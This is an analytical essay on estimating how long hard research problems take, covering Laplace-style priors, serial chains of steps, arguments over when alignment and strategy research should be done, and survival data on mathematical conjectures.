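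A few months later, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) worked out a simpler formula for the same kind of question in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. They began with Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success after n failures in a row at 1/(n + 2). The rule gives inconsistent answers when there is no natural way to divide time into trials. If a region has had no earthquake for ten years, treating the decade as one trial gives a 67% chance of another quiet decade. Treating it as ten yearly trials gives 52%, and ever shorter trials bring the figure down towards 50%.

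Sevilla and Erdil take that limit. After T years without success, the chance of none in the next t years is 1/(1 + t/T), which is again the Pareto curve with α = 1. A problem that has been open for 30 years has an even chance of staying open for another 30, or another 90 under the Jeffreys prior. These median waits differ by a factor of three because the two formulas start from different ideas of ignorance, and the data can't decide between them before the first success. Sevilla and Erdil also warn that their formula works poorly when little time has passed and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

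### How much weight to put on never

All of these formulas assume that success comes eventually. Wentworth objected that a realistic prior should give some positive probability to a hazard rate of exactly zero, meaning that nobody will ever succeed. If a coin lands heads 50 times in a row, Wentworth would think it more likely that the coin has two heads than that it lands tails once in a hundred throws.

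The coin example depends heavily on prior beliefs. A coin that lands tails 1% of the time still gives 50 heads in a row 61% of the time, so the throws barely favour the two-headed coin over that one. They favour it much more strongly over a coin of unknown bias. Someone who starts with a 1% probability that the coin has two heads, and spreads the rest evenly over all possible biases, should raise that probability to 34% after the 50 throws.

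Statisticians have long recognised the need for such a spike. Laplace's rule gives zero probability to any claim that something always happens, however often it has happened so far. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a rule that gives such claims a positive probability. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* discusses Laplace's example, in which 5,000 years of sunrises gave odds of about 1.8 million to one that the Sun would rise the next day. Even in Laplace's time, "the Sun always rises" probably deserved more weight than any other single frequency. For a research problem, the corresponding possibility is that no solution exists, or that the people working on it could not find one.

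How fast the spike grows with each failure depends on how soon one expected success. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, estimated when someone would build AGI from little more than the amount of effort since 1956 and the fact that nobody had succeeded by the end of 2020. The method deliberately ignores direct evidence of how far AI has come, so its figures are no use as a forecast today. Davidson put 10% to 20% on AGI being impossible. Starting from 10%, the 65 years of failure raise the probability of impossibility to 88% if the other 90% follows Laplace's rule with one trial a year, which implies a 50% chance of success in the first year. They raise it only to 12% if the chance for the first year is 1 in 300, Davidson's central figure.

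Wentworth's toy model behaves like the version with Laplace's rule. The group expects to find half of the findable problems within a week, so six months of failure look like strong evidence that a problem isn't findable. If finding half of them took ten years instead, with the same 20% unfindable, six months of failure would be almost no evidence of that. The group would then find 65% of the remaining problems in the next 49.5 years, instead of 13%. The argument therefore depends mostly on the one-week timescale.

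Erdil accepted that some problems might never be found, so that the chance of disaster would never fall below some level p, however long developers had. But he argued that it could still fall a long way before reaching p. Wentworth replied that it gets close to p after about a week and then hardly changes. Erdil answered that even if some problems are never found, it doesn't follow that the chance levels off within about a week, and that only the theory about mental tools supported such a short time.

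That theory didn't persuade Erdil, whose reply ended the exchange. He argued that people can narrow down a problem without having the right concepts, as the Romans did when they connected malaria with bad air without knowing how it spreads. Alignment researchers are also far from typical, he said, so they may notice things that most people miss.

Erdil seems right that the spike by itself doesn't make extra decades worthless. Wentworth's other examples don't help much either. One is the low replication rate of medical findings, which Wentworth says has persisted for a century. But researchers did eventually measure replication rates, and the toy model nearly rules out such late discoveries. The examples also reflect a selection effect, because nobody can cite a problem that nobody has noticed. Wentworth could fairly answer that a few specialists noticing a fault makes little difference if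 everyone else carries on as before.

The air conditioner example has the same weakness. Commenters pointed out that an official US efficiency rating already allows for the outdoor air that leaks in. Wentworth had claimed only that ordinary customers missed this problem and that experts miss subtler ones. A long dispute followed over how much cooling the single hose wastes. In *Preregistration* (2022), Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, set out predictions for a test. He later endorsed a summary that put the best estimate on paper at a 40% loss of efficiency.

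### What the claim covers

Wentworth's claim is about noticing flaws by trial and error, which is only part of solving a research problem. Wentworth still expects extra time to help with developing mathematical tools for understanding what goes on inside an AI system, which could reveal flaws that trial and error never would. The "never" therefore applies to a particular group of people using particular methods. If Soares is right that each generation can see past some of the concepts that trapped the one before, then every 25 years or so a new generation might solve a problem that the previous one never would.

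Even with fixed people and methods, more time can help when there are several flaws and each is fatal. Another commenter argued that there might be no fatal flaws that trial and error couldn't find, in which case a longer search could make the difference. Wentworth thought it would take a miracle for there to be none. If there are ten fatal flaws and each independently follows the toy model, the chance that all ten are findable is 11%. The chance of having found them all is 7.4% after six months and 10.7% after fifty years. Success is unlikely either way, but the extra time makes it nearly 1.5 times as likely.

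### Many small steps or one large one

In the arguments so far, solving a problem is a single event at an unknown time. A chain of steps behaves differently because quick progress in some steps tends to offset delays in others.

If a problem takes 25 independent steps, one after another, and each has a constant hazard rate and takes one year on average, then the standard deviation of each step (the typical distance from its average) is also one year. The squares of the standard deviations of independent steps add up, so the whole chain averages 25 years with a standard deviation of √25, or 5 years. That is 20% of the average, compared with 100% for a single step, so the total is more predictable in relative terms than any one step.

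Fewer and longer steps give a wider distribution with the same average:

| Steps in the chain | Average length of a step | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of finishing within 10 years | Chance of taking more than 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 years | 25 years | 33% | 14% |
| 2 | 12.5 years | 18 years | 19% | 9% |
| 5 | 5 years | 11 years | 5% | 3% |
| 25 | 1 year | 5 years | 0.005% | 0.003% |

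If the problem takes one memoryless step, a team has about a one in three chance of finishing within ten years. With 25 steps, the chance is about one in 20,000, because the team would have to be lucky on many of the steps.

The total stays fairly tight even when the individual steps are more uncertain. If each of the 25 steps is log-uniform between four days and six and a half years, a factor of about 600, the average is still about one year per step, and the total has a standard deviation of about 7.5 years.

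So a wide distribution for a long chain has to come from something the steps share or from uncertainty about how many there are. Suppose the average time per step is the same for all 25 steps but could be anything from 0.2 to 5 years, with a log-uniform distribution. The total then runs from roughly 5 to 125 years, much like the example range used for Soares's model, and the chance of finishing within ten years is about 22%. Or suppose steps average one year but the chain is equally likely to have 5, 25 or 125 of them. The chance of finishing within ten years is then about 32%, nearly all of it from the 5-step case.

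Partial dependence has a similar but smaller effect. If each pair of step lengths has a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because the same shortage of good researchers slows every step, the standard deviation of the 25-step chain rises from 5 years to 12.

The exception is that a single step with a long enough tail can dominate the whole chain, so that the other 24 hardly matter. Cotton-Barratt makes a similar point about effort, warning that one sub-question may account for nearly all of a problem's difficulty, so researchers can infer little about what remains from quick progress on the others.

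This makes a tight distribution easier to defend than it looked in Soares's model. If a 25-year piece of work consists of many small steps at a known pace, its length could be predictable to within a few years. But Soares's examples, such as finding the right concepts for thinking about minds, look like a few large steps.

Davidson also tried a model in which researchers have to achieve several goals in order before they have AGI. This mainly lowered the chance of success in the first few decades. It made little difference to the forecast for 2036, because Davidson made no assumption about how many of the goals researchers had already reached by 2020. Modeling a problem as a sequence of goals keeps a planner from expecting early success, but it doesn't help much with forecasting an old problem unless somebody knows how many of the goals researchers have already reached.

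### Evidence that would separate the distributions

Several of these distributions give similar odds at the start and then come apart as the years pass without a solution.

| Distribution | Chance in the first 10 years | Chance in the next 10 years, after 10 without success | Chance in the next 10 years, after 30 without success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 memoryless steps of one year | 0.005% | 16% | 97% |
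| One memoryless step of 25 years | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Log-uniform from 1 to 1,000 years | 33% | 15% | 8% |
| Wentworth's toy model | 80% | 0.4% | 0.06% |

One can't tell from a single problem which row is right, because it has only one solution date. With many comparable problems, one could count how many of those open at the start of each decade were solved by its end. Mathematics is the natural place to look, because conjectures often have known dates of proposal and proof.

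Such a count could still mislead, because the average rate can fall even if no individual problem's chance of being solved changes. Suppose half of a field's problems are easy, with a hazard rate of 20% a year, and half are hard, with a rate of 1%. In the first year the average rate for the open problems is 10.5%. After 20 years nearly all of the easy ones are gone, and the average rate for the rest is 1.4%. The record would look like the log-uniform row. The falling rate is the right one to use for someone who can't tell the easy problems from the hard ones, but it doesn't show that the problems themselves get harder with age.

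Partial results are more informative about a single problem. If researchers have finished some of the steps, and each was necessary, the pace can be estimated from their dates. If the steps are memoryless, four finished steps give the pace to within about 50%, and 16 give it to within about 25%. The dates don't show how many steps remain, which is harder to learn. If a problem has no partial results, it may consist of one large step, or it may be a chain whose early steps nobody has recognised as progress.

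The way to test Wentworth's view is to look at how people solved the problems that stayed open longest. If someone solves a forty-year-old problem with methods available from the beginning, and the people working on it hadn't changed much, that counts against "soon or never". If the solution needed a technique invented in year 35, that fits Wentworth's theory about mental tools, but it also fits a long chain of steps that included that technique.

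## The view that much of the work should wait

Soares's advice follows from a belief that years are scarcer than labour. Other people who worry about the same dangers have argued for nearly the opposite policy, which is to leave most research on a distant problem until the problem is closer. An early statement of this view came from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked which kinds of work people should do early and which late. (An existential risk is one that could kill everybody or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.)

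### Nearsightedness

Ord's reason for waiting is that we are "nearsighted" about time. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell how likely it is, what form it will take and what would help against it. Suppose someone spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. It may turn out that AI was not the most serious risk, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, that regulation would have worked better, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. In any of these cases, the same ten years of work would probably have achieved more later.

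Ord thinks it quite plausible that research on a specific risk is worth less than a tenth as much now as it would be later. He lists four ways in which early research loses value: it may address the wrong risk, take the wrong approach, duplicate what others would have done, or require far more effort than it would with later tools. If each of these independently removes 44% of the expected value, about a tenth is left, so the estimate doesn't require great pessimism about any one of them.

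The argument for waiting works best when people's understanding of the problem improves for reasons outside the field, for instance because engineers have built the systems that safety researchers need to study. If it improves only because somebody does the research, waiting doesn't help. Ord partly allows for this by accepting that some early research is worth doing to find out whether a risk is real and which parts of it matter. A commenter in 2014 went further and argued that people learn things from concrete research that they couldn't learn from any amount of abstract planning.

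### Growth, course setting and the exception for depth

Some other kinds of work are worth more the earlier they happen. One is what Ord calls course setting, working out whether a field is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it if so. Another is self-improvement, such as taking a degree early in a career or making an organisation less likely to collapse. The third is growth. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and an hour spent persuading other people to join the effort could produce a hundred hours of work later. But growth slows once the most easily persuaded have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or fall apart.

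Ord estimates that labour spent on growth or course setting now could produce ten times as much value. If both estimates are relative to an hour of direct research done later, an hour of growth work today is worth more than a hundred hours of direct research today. The essay therefore recommends spending the next decade mostly on growth, self-improvement and course setting, and leaving most research on specific risks to the decades after.

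One commenter replied that growth depends on research, because a movement needs something to gather around and a group that only talks about doing research attracts people who like talking about research. Ord's essay similarly concedes that early research can give a subject academic credibility and keep a movement going, but counts this as a reason to do research for the sake of growth.

The exception is serial depth, which Ord accepts would be a reason to start early if the pipeline were long enough. He compares deep research to a skyscraper, in which each storey can be built only after the one below. But this is the factor he is least certain of, and he doesn't say how many years ahead the work should begin or how to weigh an early start against the danger of working on the wrong problem. His only figure comes from the business literature, where the examples span a couple of years at most.

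Business examples are poor evidence about the hardest research problems, because firms seldom start projects they expect to last thirty years. The advice to wait depends heavily on how long the longest chain of serial work takes. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. Ord used this survey to conclude that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. If the longest chain takes two years, researchers could have waited more than twenty years before starting. If it takes 25 years, as in Soares's model, they had at most ten years to spare and perhaps none.

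Another exchange in 2014 came close to the same point. One person argued that an early researcher in a growing field does a larger share of the total work. Another replied that whoever takes the easy results leaves harder ones for everyone else, so the two effects cancel unless the amount of later work depends on how much people have already done. The second person didn't think safety research had this dependence, but a field with a long chain of steps would.

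### Leaving questions to a larger workforce

A newer version of the view relies less on nearsightedness and more on the labour that AI may soon supply. Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar (2026) write about AI strategy, which is research into what people should do about the arrival of powerful AI. In *Which questions can't we punt?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies this transition, they argue that there are more open questions than today's researchers can handle, and that AI assistance and wider public attention will at some point make far more research possible. Work that people do now on a question they could have punted, or left until then, may be worth orders of magnitude less than it seems, unless it is useful before that point, brings the extra capacity sooner, or makes that capacity better.

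The authors define an "early period" that ends a month or two after the world's capacity for strategy research reaches a hundred times its present level. They guess this will take about five years, and perhaps anywhere from 1.5 to 15. A hundredfold rise in five years means doubling every nine months. If growth is steady, the field will do as much work over those five years as it would in about 107 years at its present size, so a year of work at today's rate is less than 1% of the total.

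Vaintrob and colleagues would by default postpone any question about the later stages, unless there is an active reason to work on it now. They would put off designing a legal system for people and superintelligent agents to live under, agreeing on how to divide up galaxies, and much of the work on how governments could align a superintelligence. They would work now on how AI is likely to develop over the next few years, which checks on political power will stop working once AI is widespread, and which kinds of research people should automate first.

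This conflicts directly with Soares, whose clearest example of work that can't wait is finding the right concepts for aligning very capable systems. The authors grant that a focus on superintelligence could be reasonable on some views of the future. They also include better concepts for alignment in the work worth doing now, so the disagreement is narrower than their list of postponed subjects suggests.

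### The chance that the help never comes

In the first comment under the Forethought piece, Ord agreed that the effect is important but thought it weaker than the piece implied. Suppose there is a 50% chance that other people or machines will later do more than a hundred times as much work on a question, and a 50% chance that they will do little or no extra work. The extra work might not happen because AI advances suddenly inside one company that isn't interested in the question, because AI improves more slowly at the kind of thinking involved, or because people need the answer earlier than they expected.

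Today's work keeps its full value if the help doesn't come, but is worth less than a hundredth as much if it does. If the chance of help is p, the expected value of today's work is therefore at most (1 − p) + p/100 of what it would be without that prospect. This is about half for a 50% chance of help and about a tenth for a 90% chance.

Halving a project's value often doesn't change which project a person should choose. Someone whose best late-stage project is three times as good as their best early-stage project should keep the late-stage one if the chance of help is 50%, and drop it if the chance is 90%. The two projects are equally good at about 67%. Ord concludes that timing should be a factor in choosing what to work on, but shouldn't rule out whole subjects.

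The same reasoning applies to the field as a whole. If returns are logarithmic, the value of one more researcher is inversely proportional to the number already working on the question. A funder gets the most from a fixed budget by making that value equal across questions, which means staffing each one in proportion to its importance times the chance that help doesn't come. The middle column below follows Ord's assumption, for questions that are otherwise equally important. The last column assumes that returns diminish more slowly, with the benefit growing as the square root of the work.

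| Chance that later work makes today's redundant | Researchers, with logarithmic returns | Researchers, with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 |

With logarithmic returns, late-stage questions still get a substantial share of the budget, larger than the small first look that the Forethought authors recommend as a hedge. With square-root returns the share is much smaller, and if returns didn't diminish at all, the whole budget would go to the question in the first row. The proportional rule therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish. Logarithmic returns are a reasonable assumption for a field with many separate problems, but less so for a single deep problem, where ten researchers may finish the chain about as fast as a hundred or may be too few to finish it at all. Ord adds that the all-or-nothing choice between no help and overwhelming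 help may also affect the result.

### Which futures today's work can influence

Cotton-Barratt accepted the arithmetic but had two doubts about how Ord was using it. The first was about treating the chance of help as a discount. A researcher who works on a late-stage question is working for the futures in which help doesn't arrive in time, and should ask how much influence anyone has in those futures. They look significantly worse than the others, but an hour of work could matter either more or less in them.

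The value of work in futures where AI help doesn't arrive in time could outweigh the discount for the chance that it does. If the chance of help is 90%, work that is five times as valuable in the futures without it is worth half the original estimate instead of a tenth. If the work is only a fifth as valuable in those futures, it is worth about 2% of the estimate. Cotton-Barratt was unsure which case is closer to the truth, and added that one important use of influence may be to make help more likely to arrive in time. Ord agreed, and also accepted that asking about the futures without help is technically the right approach. In Ord's view, this is easier during a project, when a researcher can imagine that no AI advice is coming, than when choosing between projects.

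Cotton-Barratt also doubted Ord's claim that it is hard to reasonably put the chance of help as high as 90%. Cotton-Barratt replied that if technology advances enormously, some things will become so much easier than others that we can safely expect people to do the easy ones first. For example, before the industrial revolution, someone could reasonably have predicted that people would have much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon.

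Ord still thought that 90% was right for only a few questions. People outside the AI companies may not have access to the best systems, and new ideas take time to spread, so the analysis has to be ready well before the decision. AI may also become very good at engineering before it becomes good at conceptual or philosophical work. In that case, it would help least with the kind of research that Soares considers most serial.

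### What later labour cannot buy

Both versions of the view compare the value of an hour of work at different times, which makes sense when labour limits progress. But when the limit is a chain of steps that must be done in order, a field that waits for AI is in the same position as the donor who saved for ten years, because the larger workforce still has to go through every step.

Suppose the large workforce arrives in five years but doesn't shorten any step, and one team can keep a chain moving until then. In that case, starting now matters only if the chain is too long for the later workforce to finish in time but short enough for the early team. The table uses the log-uniform distribution from 1 to 128 years for the serial time.

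| Years until the deadline | Chance of finishing if work starts in 5 years | Added chance from starting now | Added chance if the early team has a 1 in 10 chance of being on the right chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | 37% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 33% | 14% | 1.4% |
| 15 | 47% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 30 | 66% | 4% | 0.4% |

Starting early is most valuable, and waiting most dangerous, when the deadline comes soon after the new labour arrives. With thirty years to go, a five-year delay does little harm under this distribution. The last column applies a discount similar to Ord's for nearsightedness, which greatly reduces the gain from starting early. Ten teams working on ten different chains would recover the full gain if one of those chains is right, and ten small teams may need few resources compared with the future workforce. Starting early would be less valuable if AI researchers also worked faster.

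The table also shows that a question isn't necessarily safe to leave even when the supply of labour is nearly certain. If the workforce has a 90% chance of arriving in five years, and the deadline is 15 years away, the chance that it arrives and then finishes the chain in time is only about 43%.

Vaintrob and colleagues observe that waiting will keep yielding more and better labour even when AI is advancing very fast, and that people should then keep postponing whatever they can. This does no harm for a shallow question, but a deep one has a last safe starting date, which comes before the deadline by the time needed to complete its chain of serial steps. If nobody knows that time to within a factor of ten, people could easily miss the date without noticing.

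### Work that can't wait

Vaintrob and colleagues make one exception explicitly because of serial time, for the question of how beings that differ vastly in mental ability or in the space they occupy could live together on healthy terms. People may not need the answer until late in the transition, but finding it could take new theory and many years of consecutive work, so the authors think that work may have to begin now. Their second reason for working on foundations is that AI may learn to do research within existing concepts before it can devise good new ones. Better concepts from human researchers would then make all later AI labour more useful.

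One commenter was sceptical about foundational work because it seemed the slowest to do and the hardest to evaluate. The slowness is a reason to start the work early if it's good, but its quality is in doubt because it's hard to evaluate. The commenter didn't know how to prioritise slow work that isn't urgent and is hard for AI, other than by making AI better at it. That might not help in time if the work is slow because its steps have to be done one after another.

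Another commenter thought the Forethought argument suited strategy research because strategy is almost purely a matter of thinking. Other preparations need more than thought and may have built-in delays. The main example was systems to detect and resist new diseases, and others were building coalitions and spreading well-informed ideas. Postponing these is risky if events later move quickly, because even a good plan takes time to carry out. On politics, the authors similarly say that people shouldn't assume everyone will be quick to follow strategic advice from AI.

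Some work that could wait may also be worth starting now for what it teaches. It's easier to hire for a job you know how to do, and a commenter suggested that, similarly, researchers who have tried a question themselves will be better at automating it and at recognising good answers. The same commenter wanted early work on the welfare of AI systems, so that bad norms don't become fixed before anyone has thought about them.

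### Looking back at the 2014 advice

In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who selects posts to feature on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew attention again to Ord's essay on the site, where people discuss how to do the most good. Tremlett asked whether the effective altruism movement had divided its resources well since 2014, and polled users on whether it should have invested more in community growth and less in research. Eleven users' icons appeared on the scale. One user, who agreed only slightly, was reluctant to second-guess a marked success, but thought the movement still lacked the talent and power to meet big problems and had several times drained energy from good sources of growth. Another thought it might have been worth copying the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages people to choose meaningful careers over highly paid ones.

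Such a small group of volunteers can't show whether Ord was right, and the question compared growth with research as a whole, without separating slow research from quick research. Slow research, like growth, takes years to produce results, and Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) lists foundational research alongside founding fields and building movements as work of this kind. A long chain of research that takes 25 years would finish in 2039 if it had begun when the essay appeared in 2014, just before the survey's median date of 2040. If it began today it would finish in 2051, while a two-year project could still wait until 2038.

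## How estimates are formed, and what past problems show

Anyone deciding whether a project can wait until 2038 needs an estimate of its serial time, which nobody can measure until the research is finished. People estimate it from how long similar problems took, how finished results depend on one another, how many years have passed without success, and what experts guess.

### How long conjectures stay open

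A reference class is a group of past cases used to forecast a new one. For hard theoretical problems, the best-documented class is mathematical conjectures (statements proposed but not yet proved), because the years of proposal and proof are often on record. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected these dates in 2014 for conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and updated the list in 2020. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal plotted the share of conjectures still open at each age (a survival curve). An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely. On that curve, an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being solved each year (a constant hazard rate), or a 14% chance over any 25 years.

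An estimate of how long conjectures take to solve has to include the ones that are still open. Suppose a list has five conjectures. Mathematicians solved one after 10 years and another after 40, and the other three have been open for 20, 60 and 100 years. The solved ones took 25 years on average, but that average leaves out the combined 180 years that the other three have gone unsolved.

Bergal used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each open conjecture up to its present age. In the example, one of the five conjectures is resolved at age 10, so 80% remain open. By age 40, the 20-year-old conjecture is no longer counted, since nobody knows whether it will stay open that long. One of the remaining three is resolved at that age, which leaves two thirds of 80%, or 53%, still open. Since this is more than half, the median is above 40 years, not near 25.

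The bias from leaving out open problems gets worse when a field is growing. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, estimated that the number of new conjectures has grown by about 2% a year. Most conjectures are therefore recent, and any recent conjecture that has already been solved must have been solved quickly. At that growth rate, if every open conjecture had a constant 1% chance of being solved each year, the average solution time would be 100 years, but the conjectures already solved would have taken only 33 years on average.

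Hisano and Sornette also worked from Wikipedia, which listed about 160 conjectures. They could date 144 of them. By January 2012, mathematicians had proved or disproved 60 of those, and 84 were still open. Hisano and Sornette could not reject a constant hazard rate of 1% a year. At that rate, a conjecture would take 100 years on average to be resolved, and half of all conjectures would be resolved within 69 years.

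A short calculation gives nearly the same rate. If the number of new conjectures grows at a steady rate and each has the same constant hazard rate, the ratio of solved to open conjectures settles at the hazard rate divided by the growth rate. Hisano and Sornette dropped all times below 20 years because they thought the list was least complete there, which apparently left 42 solved conjectures and 80 open ones. That ratio is about 0.53, so 2% growth implies a hazard rate of 1.05%. With 1% growth, the hazard rate would be 0.53%, close to Bergal's figure, so the estimate depends heavily on the growth rate.

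### Which conjectures people remember

A conjecture proved within a year or two rarely gets a name or a place on Wikipedia. Hisano and Sornette suspected that their list was missing many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to solve. If conjectures were solved at a constant rate of 1% a year, a list with 42 that took at least 20 years should also have about 35 that took less, but theirs seems to have had only 18. It should also have had about 66 open conjectures less than 20 years old, but it seems to have had 4.

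Bergal adds that especially hard conjectures may be more famous, and that people may remember an old conjecture better if somebody solved it. The first bias makes the times too long and the second could make them too short, so it isn't clear how to correct for both.

How much this matters depends on what a planner already knows about the problem. Suppose half of all conjectures are settled within five years and never get a name. The median for all conjectures is then five years, and a half-life of 117 years describes only the other half. A planner can't tell which half a new problem belongs to, but one that good researchers have failed to solve for thirty years clearly belongs to the slower half.

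The number of mathematicians has grown too. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, looked at 61 conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change in how long they took to prove. That could mean adding mathematicians does little to speed up proofs. But the sample contains only solved problems. The number of conjectures has also grown, so each one may not have received more attention than before.

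A constant rate is a poor assumption from 2026 on, because AI is now solving old problems. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists 717 named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI. Only 103 of them remained open, and 93 were partly solved. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) records the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859.

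### The middle of the distribution and the tail

Hisano and Sornette fitted four families of distribution to the times and found no significant difference in how well they fit. One was the exponential with a rate of 1% a year. Another was a lognormal, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, here with a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The two give these chances that a conjecture is still open:

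| Years since somebody proposed it | Exponential fit | Lognormal fit |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 78% | 79% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 200 | 14% | 18% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 1.2% |

The fits agree almost exactly for the first century but differ by a factor of seven at 500 years. With Hisano and Sornette's parameters for the other two families, the chance of more than 500 years is about 0.006% under the inverse Gaussian and about 12% under the Burr.

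A list of this size could not settle the matter. If the number of conjectures grows by 2% a year, fewer than 2% of them are more than 200 years old, and about one in 22,000 is more than 500 years old. A list of 144 should contain two or three conjectures older than 200 years and none older than 500. The far end of Bergal's curve also depends on a single conjecture, which took 750 years. The curve drops to zero there, and Bergal left that point out because the software could not take the logarithm of zero.

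The disagreement about the tail hardly matters for a deadline within a century. The chance of a solution within 30 years is 26% with the exponential and 25% with the lognormal. The disagreement matters more for old problems. If a conjecture is still open after 100 years, the chance of a solution in the next 100 is 63% with the exponential and 51% with the lognormal.

Both fits give a wide distribution. The middle 90% runs from 5 to 300 years for the exponential and from 9 to 480 for the lognormal, each a factor of more than 50. Famous conjectures therefore support the general idea behind the log-uniform model, although the shape of the distribution is different.

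They also count against "soon or never", at least for mathematics. If a conjecture has been open for 30 years, the chance of a solution in the next ten years is about 6% with Bergal's fit, 10% with the exponential and 11% with the lognormal. A log-uniform distribution from 1 to 1,000 years gives 8%, but Wentworth's toy model gives 0.06%. If the late solutions came from new generations with new tools, as Wentworth might argue, a longer wait can still help.

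### Forecasting P versus NP

The P versus NP problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In *New Scientist* in 2010, Arbesman and Courtland used how long 18 other problems had taken to solve to estimate a 50% chance that it would be settled by 2024, a date that has now passed. Readers objected that the method left out problems that were still open, and that mathematicians had become more numerous and better equipped over the centuries. In response, Hisano and Sornette used their larger list and estimated 41%.

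Their figure of 41% looks too high for a forecast made in 2012. They write that it allows for growth in the number of mathematicians, but a constant rate of 1% a year gives exactly 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when the question was new, to 2024. By 2012 the problem had gone unsolved for 41 of those years. At that constant rate, the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 was 11%.

P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). This is only weak evidence against the forecasts, because an event with a 41% chance fails to happen 59% of the time. It favours the 11% figure over the 41% figure by about 1.5 to 1.

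Experts also know things about this problem that no reference class reflects. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, notes that three proven barriers rule out whole families of proof techniques. Maier was writing about a public attempt in which AI agents had produced 457 computer-checked lemmas in about twenty hours. The lemmas are real results, but nobody knows how many of them a proof would need, so Maier doesn't treat the count as a sign that an answer is closer.

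### Time to proof and serial time

The time from conjecture to proof gives an upper limit on the serial time needed for the steps that remained when the conjecture was proposed, at the pace of the people who solved it. If mathematicians prove a conjecture after 100 years, those steps took at most 100 years, but they may have taken only five if nobody worked on the conjecture for the other 95. An open conjecture has no proof date, so its age gives no upper limit.

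We also can't tell from the shape of the survival curve whether a typical conjecture needs one large step or a chain of small ones. Each conjecture might need a single lucky idea with a 1% chance of arriving each year. Or each might need a fixed number of one-year steps, with the number varying between conjectures so that the total times follow the same curve. A planner would treat these cases differently, because somebody who knew how many steps a conjecture needed could predict the year of its proof in the second case, but nobody could in the first.

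### The shape of a finished library

The dates when a problem was proposed and proved don't show the steps in between, but a formal library such as Mathlib records every dependency. Mathlib has 84 logical layers, with an average of more than 3,600 declarations each, so if all the statements and proofs were already known and only had to be written out, thousands of people could share the work.

The graph of files is narrower as well as deeper. Li and colleagues sort the files into 154 layers, so that each file depends only on files in lower layers. The average layer has 49 files but the median has only 25, because the top layer holds 1,433 files that no other file uses. A team of 50 working one layer at a time would have idle members in more than half the layers.

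Li and colleagues report a parallelism ratio of 22.4, which they calculate by dividing the 7,563 files by the 161 on the longest path. That division actually gives about 47. The 161 also can't be right for this graph, because a path through 154 layers passes through at most 154 files. Using 154 gives a ratio of about 49. The correction roughly doubles the apparent room for parallel work, assuming every file takes equally long to compile.

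Li and colleagues also deleted the 17.5% of file imports that are redundant and found that the number of layers stayed the same, which they take as a sign that the depth is logically necessary. This result is not evidence for that, because deleting redundant imports cannot change the depth. An import is redundant when a longer path already connects the two files, so the longest path, which determines the depth, never contains one. The much shallower graph of declarations is better evidence, and it suggests that the depth is not logically necessary.

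The order of dependency in the library also differs greatly from the order of discovery. The longest path of files starts from a result about prime numbers in arithmetic progressions and runs down through special functions, measure theory, topology and logic to a small software tool that checks how files are organised. Dirichlet proved the classical theorem about such primes in 1837, more than sixty years before Lebesgue developed modern measure theory. Mathlib's version depends on measure theory because its contributors chose to build number theory on later, general foundations.

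A finished library can therefore be deeper than the original chain of discovery. It can also be shallower, because it leaves out failed attempts and the examples that led people to the right definition. Li and colleagues point out that motivating ideas, counterexamples and analogies between fields guide mathematicians but are not recorded in the formal graph. If nobody would have thought of a definition without first seeing a certain counterexample, finding that counterexample was a step in the chain of discovery, even though no proof uses it.

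The depth also depends on which proofs people happened to write down. About 44% of the dependencies in Mathlib come only from proofs, not from theorem statements, so a different proof of the same theorem could remove them. An open problem has no known proof to measure.

### Years already spent without success

A planner who has no list of steps can still use the fact that people have tried and failed. Davidson generalised Laplace's rule of succession to do this for AGI, and the same method works for any unsolved problem. It treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. The forecaster first chooses the probability that the first trial succeeds, 1/N, and then lowers the estimate with each failure. After n failed years:

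Chance of success in the next year = 1/(N + n/v)

Davidson calls v the number of virtual successes, and it sets how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. Suppose that estimate was 1 in 100 and 50 years have passed without success. The estimate falls to 1 in 105 with v = 10, 1 in 150 with v = 1, and 1 in 600 with v = 0.1. Davidson found values of v between 0.5 and 1 most reasonable. Laplace's rule is the case with N = 2 and v = 1.

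With v = 1, the chance of success within the next t years is t/(N + n + t − 1). The table gives the result for the next 25 years.

| First-trial probability | If work began 20 years ago | If work began 70 years ago |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 54% | 26% |
| 1 in 50 | 27% | 17% |
| 1 in 170 | 12% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4% | 2.3% |

The start date matters a lot in the first row but hardly matters in the last, where the forecaster never expected early success. Davidson rejects Laplace's even odds of success in the first year because ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly.

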